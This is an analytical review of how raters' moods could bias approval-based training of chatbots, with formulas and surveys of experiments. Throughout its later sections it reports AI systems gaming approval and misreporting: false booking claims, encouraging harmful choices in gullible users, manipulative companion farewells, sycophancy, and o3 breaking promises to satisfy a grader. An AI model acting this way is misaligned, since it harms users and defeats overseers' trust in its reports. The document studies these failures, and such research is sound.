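Asking people about both their mood and their satisfaction may not show whether mood affects their ratings, because the two questions can overlap. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) measures satisfaction with a chatbot partly by whether people "felt excited" while using it, and partly by whether they found it a valuable tool. People in a good mood will tend to score higher on the first of these, so mood would correlate with total satisfaction even if it had no effect on what people thought of the answers.

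Even when mood and approval are measured with separate questions, a useful answer can improve both. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that tries to change how people think about a relationship that has ended. It reduced users' distress, and they were more willing to recommend it (an average of 7.92 on a scale from 0 to 10) than the control group was to recommend an app that only gave them surveys (5.80, d = 0.92). But the chatbot was meant to make people feel better, and 62 per cent of its users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19 per cent of the control group, so they had good reason to recommend it.

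The more specific questions in that trial are more informative about mood, because a general good mood should make people rate everything higher, including how easy the system was to use. The chatbot group gave slightly higher scores for ease of use (6.51 compared with 6.37, d of about 0.17), but the gap was much larger for whether the system met their needs (0.58) and for empathy and support (1.16). Most of the extra approval therefore seems to have been about what the chatbot did for people. A good mood might produce a difference about the size of the one in ease of use, but a chat may also be easier to use than a survey, and scores so high leave little room to rise.

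These studies give good evidence that people prefer pleasant answers, especially ones that take their side. The preference for a cheerful tone alone is weaker, and much of it may arise because the cheerful answers were longer and came from better models. Nobody has yet separated the effect of mood from the other reasons for these preferences. A user who is told she handled a quarrel well may believe it, think better of herself, like the chatbot's wording and cheer up, all before she clicks the thumbs-up. If the same sentence caused all of these reactions, a statistical test of mediation can't show which of them led to the click. Finding out would take an experiment that changed her mood without changing the answer.

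## How strong the training pressure would be

A mood that raises ratings changes a model only if training credits the higher rating to the answer that caused the mood. Whether it does depends on how developers collect ratings. No experiment has measured this pressure, so the conclusions here about where it should be strong and where it should vanish depend on a few simple assumptions.

### A rating of one answer

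Suppose that a single rating is the sum of three things:

rating = quality + b × mood + noise

Mood here means the rater's mood when she gives the rating, which is the sum of the mood she arrived with and any lift the answer gave her. The fraction of that mood that carries over into her rating is b, which the earlier estimates put between a ninth and a third.

The moods raters arrive with average out over many ratings, but a lift caused by the answer itself recurs each time the answer is rated. If a joke lifts mood by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood raises ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation, answers with the joke get ratings 0.05 standard deviations higher on average. A reward model trained on those ratings can't distinguish this increase from a difference in quality, so it will score the joke as if it made the answer better.

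Moods that come from the topic are less of a problem. People who ask about a bereavement are sadder than people who ask about a barbecue, and they may give lower ratings whatever the chatbot writes. But training algorithms commonly compare several answers to the same prompt, so a mood that lowers all the scores doesn't favour any one answer.

### Two answers side by side

Now suppose an annotator reads two answers about the wine stain, one with a joke and one without, and then chooses. By the time she chooses, the joke has cheered her up, and her mood adds the same amount to her opinion of both answers:

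(quality of joking answer + b × mood) − (quality of plain answer + b × mood) = difference in quality

The rater's mood cancels out of the comparison, no matter how cheerful she is or how easily moods sway her. If raters really behaved like this, side-by-side comparisons would not reward a model for putting them in a good mood.

Real raters probably don't behave quite like this. The annotator may prefer the joking answer because she remembers that it made her laugh. Her amusement is then integral affect, which favors only that answer, and reading both answers before choosing does nothing to remove it.

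She may also make up her mind about each answer as she reads it. Suppose she gives each one a private score straight away and never revises it, and that a fraction k of the joke's lift is left when she scores the next answer. The joking answer's advantage from mood then depends on the order:

- joke first: b × lift × (1 − k)
- joke last: b × lift
- average over both orders: b × lift × (1 − k/2)

If the mood doesn't fade (k = 1), half of the advantage remains on average, because a rater who reads the plain answer first scores it before the other answer has cheered her up. If the mood fades completely between answers, all of the advantage remains. Most raters presumably fall somewhere between scoring each answer as they read it and waiting until the end to score both, so comparison should weaken the pressure without removing it.

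The cancellation also assumes that a good mood helps every answer equally. According to Västfjäll and colleagues, mood matters most when what is being judged evokes little emotion, so the joke might help a dull answer beside it more than the answer that contains it. And if cheerful people check less carefully, differences in quality will count for less, so a joke would help the worse answer, whichever answer contained it.

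### Moods that last into the next answer

A joke in one answer may put a rater in a good mood and lead her to rate the next answer more generously, but this doesn't raise the rating of the answer that contained the joke. The next answer may come from another model or deal with another subject, so the extra generosity is noise in the reward model's training data.

The same holds within a conversation if developers train each reply separately, as Meta did with its chat characters. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's results, revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does act on it. The incentive to joke early to raise later ratings is present in any long conversation, but scoring each reply separately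 should keep it from being revealed.

Krueger and colleagues showed that learners sometimes act on such incentives. In one of their tests, a simple learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round. The researchers trained it only on its current score, so it should never cooperate, and ordinary learners rarely did. But learners often cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Copies that had been cooperating scored higher, so they survived.

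A company makes a similar selection when it tries several versions of a chatbot on live users and keeps the one with the most thumbs-ups. A version that jokes early and gets more thumbs-ups later would win, even if training on individual replies had never rewarded the early jokes.

Krueger and colleagues found another leak that doesn't require such selection. A standard method called Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. When a learner usually repeats its last move, cooperating now tends to follow earlier cooperation, which improves the score, so the learner links cooperating now with a better score. A chatbot's manner is just as consistent. If its fifth reply is cheerful, its second probably was too, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups from many conversations could attribute to the fifth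 reply's cheerfulness the goodwill that the second reply produced. Comparing two possible fifth replies to the same conversation would avoid this, since both follow the same second reply.

The researchers' remedy was to rotate learners through different copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its environment, another benefits. This nearly always worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender. Annotation queues that mix answers from many models unintentionally do roughly the same thing, because one model's joke puts the annotator in a better mood for the next model's answer. When a user talks to the same chatbot every day, there is no such rotation, so the chatbot itself can benefit later from the good mood it creates.

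### One rating for a whole conversation

The pressure should be greatest when a long conversation gets a single rating at its end, because every reply can improve the mood in which the user gives that rating, and every reply shares in the reward. If each of five replies lifts the user's mood by 0.1 standard deviations, and half of any lift fades before the next reply, the user's mood ends 0.19 standard deviations above where it started, almost twice the lift from a single reply. The user also isn't comparing the conversation with a rival one, which would benefit from the same improved mood.

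*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for helping simulated users manage their emotions, describes how a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) handles such rewards. GRPO generates several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it gives every reply in a conversation the same credit for the final result. A joke in the second reply therefore gets as much credit as the advice in the fifth, and so does a clumsy remark that upset the user for a while. This makes learning slow, because it takes many conversations to identify which replies helped. *EIBench* speeds up learning with an extra reward for each reply that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. That reward suits the benchmark's purpose, but in a general assistant it would directly reinforce improving the user's mood, whatever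 the quality of the advice.

### Judging in the mood the answer created

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the general form of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most training methods assume that people's standards stay fixed while an AI system works for them. Carroll and colleagues instead allow those standards to change, including through the system's influence. In their account, the change happens in a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as emotions, preferences and beliefs.

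In their main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now score each step of this at −100, but once converted he would score each one at +100. If Bob scores every step as he feels at the time, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it has a net gain from the third step on. If Bob scores everything at the end, the system gains even when there is only one step, because he has already been converted by the time he scores it.

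Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to a setup in which the person judges at the end, since raters compare answers after reading them. This fits mood well, because an answer that cheers someone up has already done so by the time they rate it. A model can therefore benefit without long-term planning. Training each reply separately can hide the benefit of improving a rater's mood for later replies, but the model still benefits when the improved mood raises the rating of the current one.

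Longer horizons (the stretch of future reward that training takes into account) give slow forms of influence time to earn reward, but they can also expose harms that short horizons hide. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that always shows clickbait if it optimises only for the next click, but avoids it with a longer horizon, because clickbait gradually destroys users' trust. Constant jokes may wear users out in the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, makes a related objection to preference labels from single sessions, arguing that these labels give too much weight to "immediate affect repair" at the expense of benefits that take longer to appear.

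These arguments concern what training rewards. Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples in which they know exactly how each person's standards change, and they tested nothing on real people. The examples show that an incentive can exist under certain conditions, but estimating its size requires other evidence.

### From shifted ratings to a changed model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk provide formulas for the size of the training pressure. They wrote the formulas for job strain rather than mood-shifting and report no measurements, so their numbers are illustrative. But the formulas apply to anything that pushes preferences in a consistent direction, including a mood that an answer caused.

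Suppose raters would normally choose one answer over another with probability p₀. For a share f of the labels, something raises that probability by δ. The probability in the whole data set is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

If strain affects 20 per cent of the labels (f) and raises the chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points (δ), a 50–50 split becomes 53 to 47 in that answer's favour. For mood-shifting, f would be the share of raters whose mood the answer changes, and δ would be the effect of that change on their choices.

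The reward model then has to give the two answers scores that fit the data. In the usual method, the difference between their scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. The shifted labels therefore widen the difference by

Δr = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

which is about 0.12 for a move from 50 to 53 per cent.

Finally, training adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and λ is the strength of that penalty. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, the shifted labels change the odds of the favoured answer against the other by

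new odds = old odds × e^(Δr/λ)

When the penalty is weak (a small λ), a small difference in score can produce a large difference in behaviour. With λ = 0.1, a Δr of 0.12 would multiply the odds by about 3.3.

### Why more raters don't help

When raters' moods are unconnected with the answers, their small effects average out over many ratings because they push the data in no particular direction.

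Averaging does not cancel a shift in one direction. Suppose a feature raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 53 per cent. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the measured win rate is 5 percentage points, so the shift will usually be hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, a sixth of the shift. More data therefore lets the reward model learn the bias more accurately.

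This result holds even when raters share an office or a vendor. The average shift stays the same size, but it becomes harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between colleagues' judgments is 0.1, their ratings contain about as much information as those of 48 independent people. An auditor looking for the shift could therefore have far less evidence than the same number of independent raters would provide.

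An experiment with simulated users shows how much the share f can matter. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a language model to hold supportive conversations, rewarding it according to the user's emotion score at the end. Another language model played the users, and the researchers varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the trained model 500 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be at fault.

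The original model endorsed about 34 per cent of these people. Endorsement rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of training users who were validation-seekers. Models trained without any validation-seekers stayed at 34 to 36 per cent. The trained models couldn't identify who wanted validation, so they became more likely to endorse everyone. After training, endorsement rose by 11 points even for people who asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 points for people who made no request.

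A minority of users changed how the model treated all users, which is close to what the formula predicts. When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it mostly endorsed the validation-seekers, much as Williams and colleagues had found in 2025 when users' traits were visible. But the experiment measured endorsement, which is sycophancy, and used emotion scores made up by a language model, so it can't show how strongly real people's moods would affect training.

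### A worked example

The formulas convert an effect on ratings into a change in behaviour. Suppose a joke raises raters' liking for an answer by d = 0.1, which is a high estimate for a practical question but plausible for a long conversation about something painful. Assume also that the developers' method of collecting ratings doesn't reduce this effect.

The answer with the joke is liked 0.1 more on average than an equally good answer without it. Liking for each answer varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The average lead is therefore 0.071 standard deviations, which under a normal distribution gives the joking answer a 52.8 per cent chance of winning. Δr is the log of the odds, ln(52.8/47.2), or about 0.11. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the joke by e^(0.11/0.1), or roughly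 3.

| Effect on liking (d) | Chance of beating an equal answer | Δr | Odds multiplied by, if λ = 1 | if λ = 0.1 | if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.6% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 51.4% | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 0.11 | 1.12 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.15 | 54.2% | 0.17 | 1.18 | 5.4 | 30 |

The effect of roughly tripling the odds of a joke depends on how often the model joked before. A model that joked in 1 per cent of its answers would now joke in about 3 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent would rise to about 26 per cent, and 50 per cent to about 76 per cent. If the model never joked, there would be no jokes for training to select.

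The penalty λ matters at least as much as the psychology of mood. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling Δr, and developers choose λ for reasons unrelated to mood. The table's columns are not forecasts for particular systems, because whether a given λ is weak or strong depends on the scale of the reward.

### Reasons to expect less

The formula describes a policy that has reached the ideal balance between reward and penalty, which real training may never do. Zhang and colleagues used a λ of 0.01, though with a different kind of reward. In the worked example, that value would multiply the odds of the joke by about 80,000. A finite training run is unlikely to come close to that, so when λ is very small, the amount of training probably limits the change more than the penalty does.

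Differences in quality also matter far more than a mood effect of this size. If an answer beats its rival on quality 60 per cent of the time, training with λ = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 58, compared with 3 for the joke. The model can often get both gains by adding a joke to a good answer. But the joke may take up space or distract from the instructions. If the answer would then win only 47 per cent of the time without the effect on mood, the loss in quality cancels the gain from mood.

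Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the condition more generally. For a given prompt, a behaviour becomes more common only if, among the answers the original model would give, those that show the behaviour tend to get higher rewards. The difference in reward can come from the behaviour itself or from anything that tends to accompany it. The size of the change also depends on how much the original model's answers vary in whether they show the behaviour, and is close to zero if the model nearly always or almost never shows it.

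The researchers tested the idea on agreement with users' false beliefs. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others as the number of answers grew. The same optimisation can evidently push a behaviour in opposite directions on different subjects. Jokes might become more common in answers about recipes and disappear from answers about tax, even if their average effect on raters' moods was positive.

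Strong dislikes also count for more than mild preferences. Suppose a joking answer has a 60 per cent chance of winning in nine out of ten comparisons, but only a 2 per cent chance in the tenth, where the rival is very good or the joke is offensive. It wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But its average advantage is slightly negative because the reward is based on the logarithm of the odds, so weak training would make joking rarer.

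The pressure may also depend on who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, partly because such raters share any mistaken belief the prompt expresses. The case seems at least as strong for mood, because a user who asked for comfort receives it herself, while an annotator only reads how a chatbot comforted somebody else.

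### Cheerfulness that spreads for other reasons

A feature can also spread without affecting any rater. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how this happens. For a trait that can be read off the text, it reduces to

change in average trait = covariance (trait, change in probability)

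where the change in probability is the factor by which training makes an answer more or less likely. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they rewarded only quality. A trait that tended to accompany good answers became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad answers became rarer, though neither had any effect on the reward.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from another person in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the hint. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed nearly every wrong hint in the tests.

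Cheerfulness could spread in the same way if models sound more pleased when they have solved the problem, as Connor Chen and colleagues suspect happens on Arena. It could equally become rarer if cheerful answers tend to be vague. Either correlation could outweigh an effect on liking as small as d = 0.1, so whether a model becomes more cheerful during training is only weak evidence of whether mood had an effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, but it was not designed around raters' moods.

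### Imperfect and competing rewards

The reward model may not learn the effect. A researcher would need about 2,500 comparisons between answers that differ only in the joke to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a win rate of 52.8 per cent. Large data sets contain far more comparisons than that, but the answers in them differ in many ways at once, and jokes differ from each other. A reward model might instead learn to reward exclamation marks, which are easier to recognise than whatever actually cheered raters up, and training would then produce exclamation marks. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want, which a policy can over-optimise. A model trained hard on a poor proxy for good moods might therefore stop improving anyone's mood.

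Training also rewards things other than approval, such as answers that developers can check automatically. If approval made up a quarter of the total reward and the other rewards did not depend on jokes, the Δr in the worked example would fall from 0.11 to about 0.03, and the odds of a joke would rise by a third instead of tripling. Later stages of training could reduce the effect further, or leave it unchanged if they cover only mathematics and code.

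Raters may tire of cheerfulness. The fortieth joke about red wine is less amusing than the first, and once every answer contains a joke, no answer gains an advantage from having one. But a reward model keeps giving jokes the score they earned when they were rare, until the developers retrain it on new ratings. Within one round of training, a policy could therefore learn to joke more than people enjoy.

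More rounds of training can also compound the effect. If raters reacted the same way each time, and each round measured drift from the previous round's model, a model that joked in 10 per cent of its answers would joke in about 26 per cent after one round, 51 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three. If raters had tired of the jokes by the second round, the increase would slow or reverse.

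## What models trained on approval have learned

The formulas predict that training can turn a small but consistent bias in ratings into a habit in the model. Several research teams have trained models on people's real or simulated reactions, and companies have described a few cases from live products. The models usually learned to do whatever earned reward, including being cheerful, flattering people and lying. But no training experiment appears to have measured raters' moods between the answer and the rating, so none shows that a behaviour earned reward because it improved someone's mood.

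### Training on users' feelings

Researchers were training chatbots on users' feelings before ChatGPT existed. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 small chatbots, then trained new chatbots on them. A reply earned more reward if the user's next message was positive in tone, was long or contained laughter, measured by counting "ha"s. Most versions were also trained with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

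Without the penalty, the chatbots asked a question in every turn and padded each reply to the maximum length with near-nonsense. The penalty kept them readable, and they became more polite, supportive and cheerful. The researchers hadn't rewarded cheerful wording directly, so the chatbots presumably learned it because people had responded well to it in the collected conversations.

The team then trained a separate chatbot on each reward, and people recruited online rated the chatbots on five qualities. The chatbot trained on users' sentiment had the highest total, 15.4 out of 35. The one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes got 13.0, though the margins of error overlap. Jaques and colleagues think users had voted too rarely for the votes to be very useful.

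The tone of a message is a poor measure of the writer's mood. In one published conversation, the chatbot apologised for no clear reason, and the user told it not to be sorry because it had done a good job. The user's reply was positive, but may just have been kind. The trained chatbots also got more of the rewarded reactions than the original model, but their quality ratings were no better. If the reactions reflected better moods, and better moods raise ratings, the ratings should have risen too. But only 90 people gave ratings, so a small rise could easily have gone unnoticed.

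In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on 3.1 million messages from Meta's public chatbot, BlenderBot, and the users' replies. They trained classifiers to predict features of a user's next message, such as whether it would be joyful. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model labelled the faults in each.

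| What the classifier looked for in the user's next message | Wins minus losses against ordinary replies (points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| Positive tone, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

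Choosing replies for users' joy halved the share of controversial replies, while choosing them to get any response raised it, perhaps because people tend to answer a provocation. The crowdworkers still preferred the replies chosen for joy, even though they hadn't taken part in the conversations and so hadn't been cheered up by earlier jokes. Users' joy therefore probably reflected better replies, at least in part, and some of the extra approval was deserved.

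*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user's feelings as the reward. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played people with emotional problems and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score became the reward. A small open model trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test that used the same kind of score, close to the best commercial models of the time. It learned to praise users and acknowledge feelings they hadn't stated, but still rarely gave advice. Versions that didn't write out their reasoning before replying tended to settle on stock lines such as "I'm here for you".

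DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may be skill at pleasing DeepSeek-V3. Training on simulated users who showed less emotion and accepted fewer suggestions also produced worse results. Real users often give little sign of how they feel, so a model might learn more slowly from them than these simulations suggest.

Models can evidently learn to write replies that improve a simulated mood when that mood is the reward. But Wang and colleagues' set-up leaves out the doubtful step, in which an evaluator's feelings affect their rating. A similar reward made Zhang and colleagues' model endorse more people who were in the wrong, so even rewarding good feelings directly can produce sycophancy.

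### Hearts, thumbs and the GPT-4o update

Meta's experiment with hearts is the closest case with real users. Longer answers may explain much of the success of cheerful models on Arena, but Han and colleagues report that replies in this experiment stayed about the same length, so the extra hearts didn't come from longer answers. The trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user was having a bad day, and the reward model scored a reply that added that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources higher than one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind.

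The same reward model seemed poor at telling factual replies from false ones. A second reward model, trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness, scored the replies 4 per cent lower when hearts had a small weight in training and 16 per cent lower when the weight was larger. Han and colleagues explain the drop by saying that more effort on winning hearts leaves less for helpfulness. They found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so the drop doesn't mean that cheerful replies are less helpful in themselves.

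OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of approval training going wrong. It combined several changes, including improvements to ChatGPT's memory of users, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model did well in automated tests, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none of OpenAI's launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and release it.

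The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI only partly blames user feedback. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made the effects worse in some cases. Its account includes no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much difference that reward made.

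OpenAI's A/B tests tracked ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, but apparently not how people felt. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. A man who is furious with his brother may give a high rating to a sycophantic reply that takes his side, even if it leaves him angrier.

Raters could also make a model sycophantic without having a general taste for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of preference data, one of them from Arena. People's preference for validating answers depended on what the user's claim was about and whether it was valid, rather than false or unsupported. If a data set is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, and a model trained on their choices can still learn that agreeing with users wins approval.

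### Keeping people in the conversation

Companion apps have a commercial reason to reward longer chats rather than approval, because they earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases when people keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps after a brief chat. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37 per cent of the time on average. Their chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted that the user would miss something, or pretended to grab the user's arm. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did any of this.

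The researchers then had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4, which answered their goodbye in one of six ways. People sent another 0.23 messages on average after a polite farewell, and 3.6 when the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing.

Unlike the training experiments, this one measured feelings as an intermediate step. People rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read the farewell, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the one more thing, and anger helped explain why they wrote more after every kind of manipulative farewell. Enjoyment and guilt had no detectable role. However, people gave these ratings after the conversation ended, so what happened after the farewell may have coloured their memory of it. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after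 the manipulative farewells, three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving.

So an emotional appeal can change what people do while making them feel worse. In a final experiment, such farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app. They would be a poor way to win a thumbs-up, but they could score well in a system that rewards continued chatting. Meta's model, trained on hearts, had the opposite problem and said goodbye too often.

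The audit doesn't show that training produced the appeals, though. Developers may have written clingy characters into the chatbots' instructions, or the models may have picked up the lines from romantic fiction.

### Singling out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model would learn from thumbs-ups if some users approved of harmful replies. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, and another language model gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that such users might give. An algorithm designed for single ratings then made approved replies more likely, and the next round began. The researchers built four settings:

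| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see | To claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Leading an undecided user to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoy it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user into it |
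| Political questions | Agreeing with the opinion implied by the question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had mostly behaved well. It didn't always show up in standard tests, where the trained models often scored no worse than before for sycophancy or toxicity.

In those runs, harmful replies could win every user's approval. For therapy talk, the researchers also tried a mix of users, most of whom disapproved of harmful replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly. It could tell them apart because the background information in each conversation hinted that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Without such clues, a model may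 treat everyone a little worse, as Zhang and colleagues' model did.

The researchers also gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad for reasoning before they replied. Some of the reasoning looked like a deliberate strategy for manipulating the user. More often, the reasoning justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded.

The users were all simulated, and the simulation had no variable for mood. The researchers chose what these users would approve of, so the experiment can't show how common such tastes are, but it does show that training can exploit them even when they are rare. The risky-choice setting comes closest to mood. Users who took the harmful step had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly, which resembles a good mood carrying over from one reply to the next. But the researchers wrote the good experience into the simulation, and they call this part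 of the design unrealistic.

### Warmth without any ratings

A model can also become warmer and less reliable without being trained on anyone's approval. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real chatbot conversations and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

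The warm models' error rates on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap was 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. To check whether retraining itself caused the errors, the team trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate.

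If approval training makes a model warmer, it may therefore also make the model less accurate, even if no rater ever prefers a wrong answer. The result also makes targeting harder to identify. Ibrahim and colleagues' models had only learned to copy a warm style, but they behaved much like a model that tells comforting falsehoods to sad people because it has learned they are easy to please.

### When a model shapes its own ratings

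Developers often collect ratings of answers written by the model they are training, so the model's habits affect what it can learn from the ratings. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case in *Alignment Tampering*. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of their model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

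When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers that differed in little except the word "AI", it chose the one without the word 79 per cent of the time. But among the answers it ranked for training, the good ones contained the word and the poor ones didn't, so a reward model trained on those rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77 per cent of similar pairs. Further training raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. People who ranked the answers also preferred the ones with "AI", so the problem wasn't limited to model judges. In a version where answers with and without the word were equally good, the word didn't become more common.

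The word spread because it accompanied good answers, as traits did in Soubki and colleagues' simulation. But Hahm and colleagues created that link on purpose. Their model also influenced the data without affecting the raters' state of mind, so the result isn't evidence that models learn to shift raters' moods.

A bias that enters the data in one round might grow in the next, as the jokes did in the worked example. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning on synthetic documents rarely strengthened a trait. According to the paper, repeated training on preferences could more plausibly do so, because users may keep favouring warmth, optimism or sycophancy, at least until the trait becomes extreme.

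### Learning what the grader wants

A model that plans to improve raters' moods must have some idea of who is judging it and what they reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of awareness in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used versions saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

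The researchers fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents to change its beliefs. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. Another set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences in coding style more strongly than earlier versions did when those preferences conflicted with users' or developers'. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, training changed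 the models' choices much less.

The task was the same for every copy, so the difference in behaviour must have come from what the documents had taught each one. This is much better evidence of an aim than a pattern in a model's ordinary answers would be. But the grader in the documents was automatic and had no mood to improve. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may reason about graders in agentic tasks, where it works through many steps on its own, but in ordinary chat rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users. Mood would matter most in chat, so o3's behaviour on coding tasks is only a rough guide.

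### How the three claims stand

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference data sets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and often the time, but seldom anything about the rater's state, workload or previous tasks. Researchers can't easily add measurements of mood afterwards, so anyone testing the claims on existing data has to infer mood from the wording of messages or the hour of the day.

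The most modest claim, that training makes mood-lifting features more common because they win approval, has the best support. Meta's experiment with hearts showed that training on approval can make a model's manner more cheerful, and Jaques and colleagues found a similar change with different rewards and much simpler models. It is much less certain that the cheerful manner won approval by improving people's moods.

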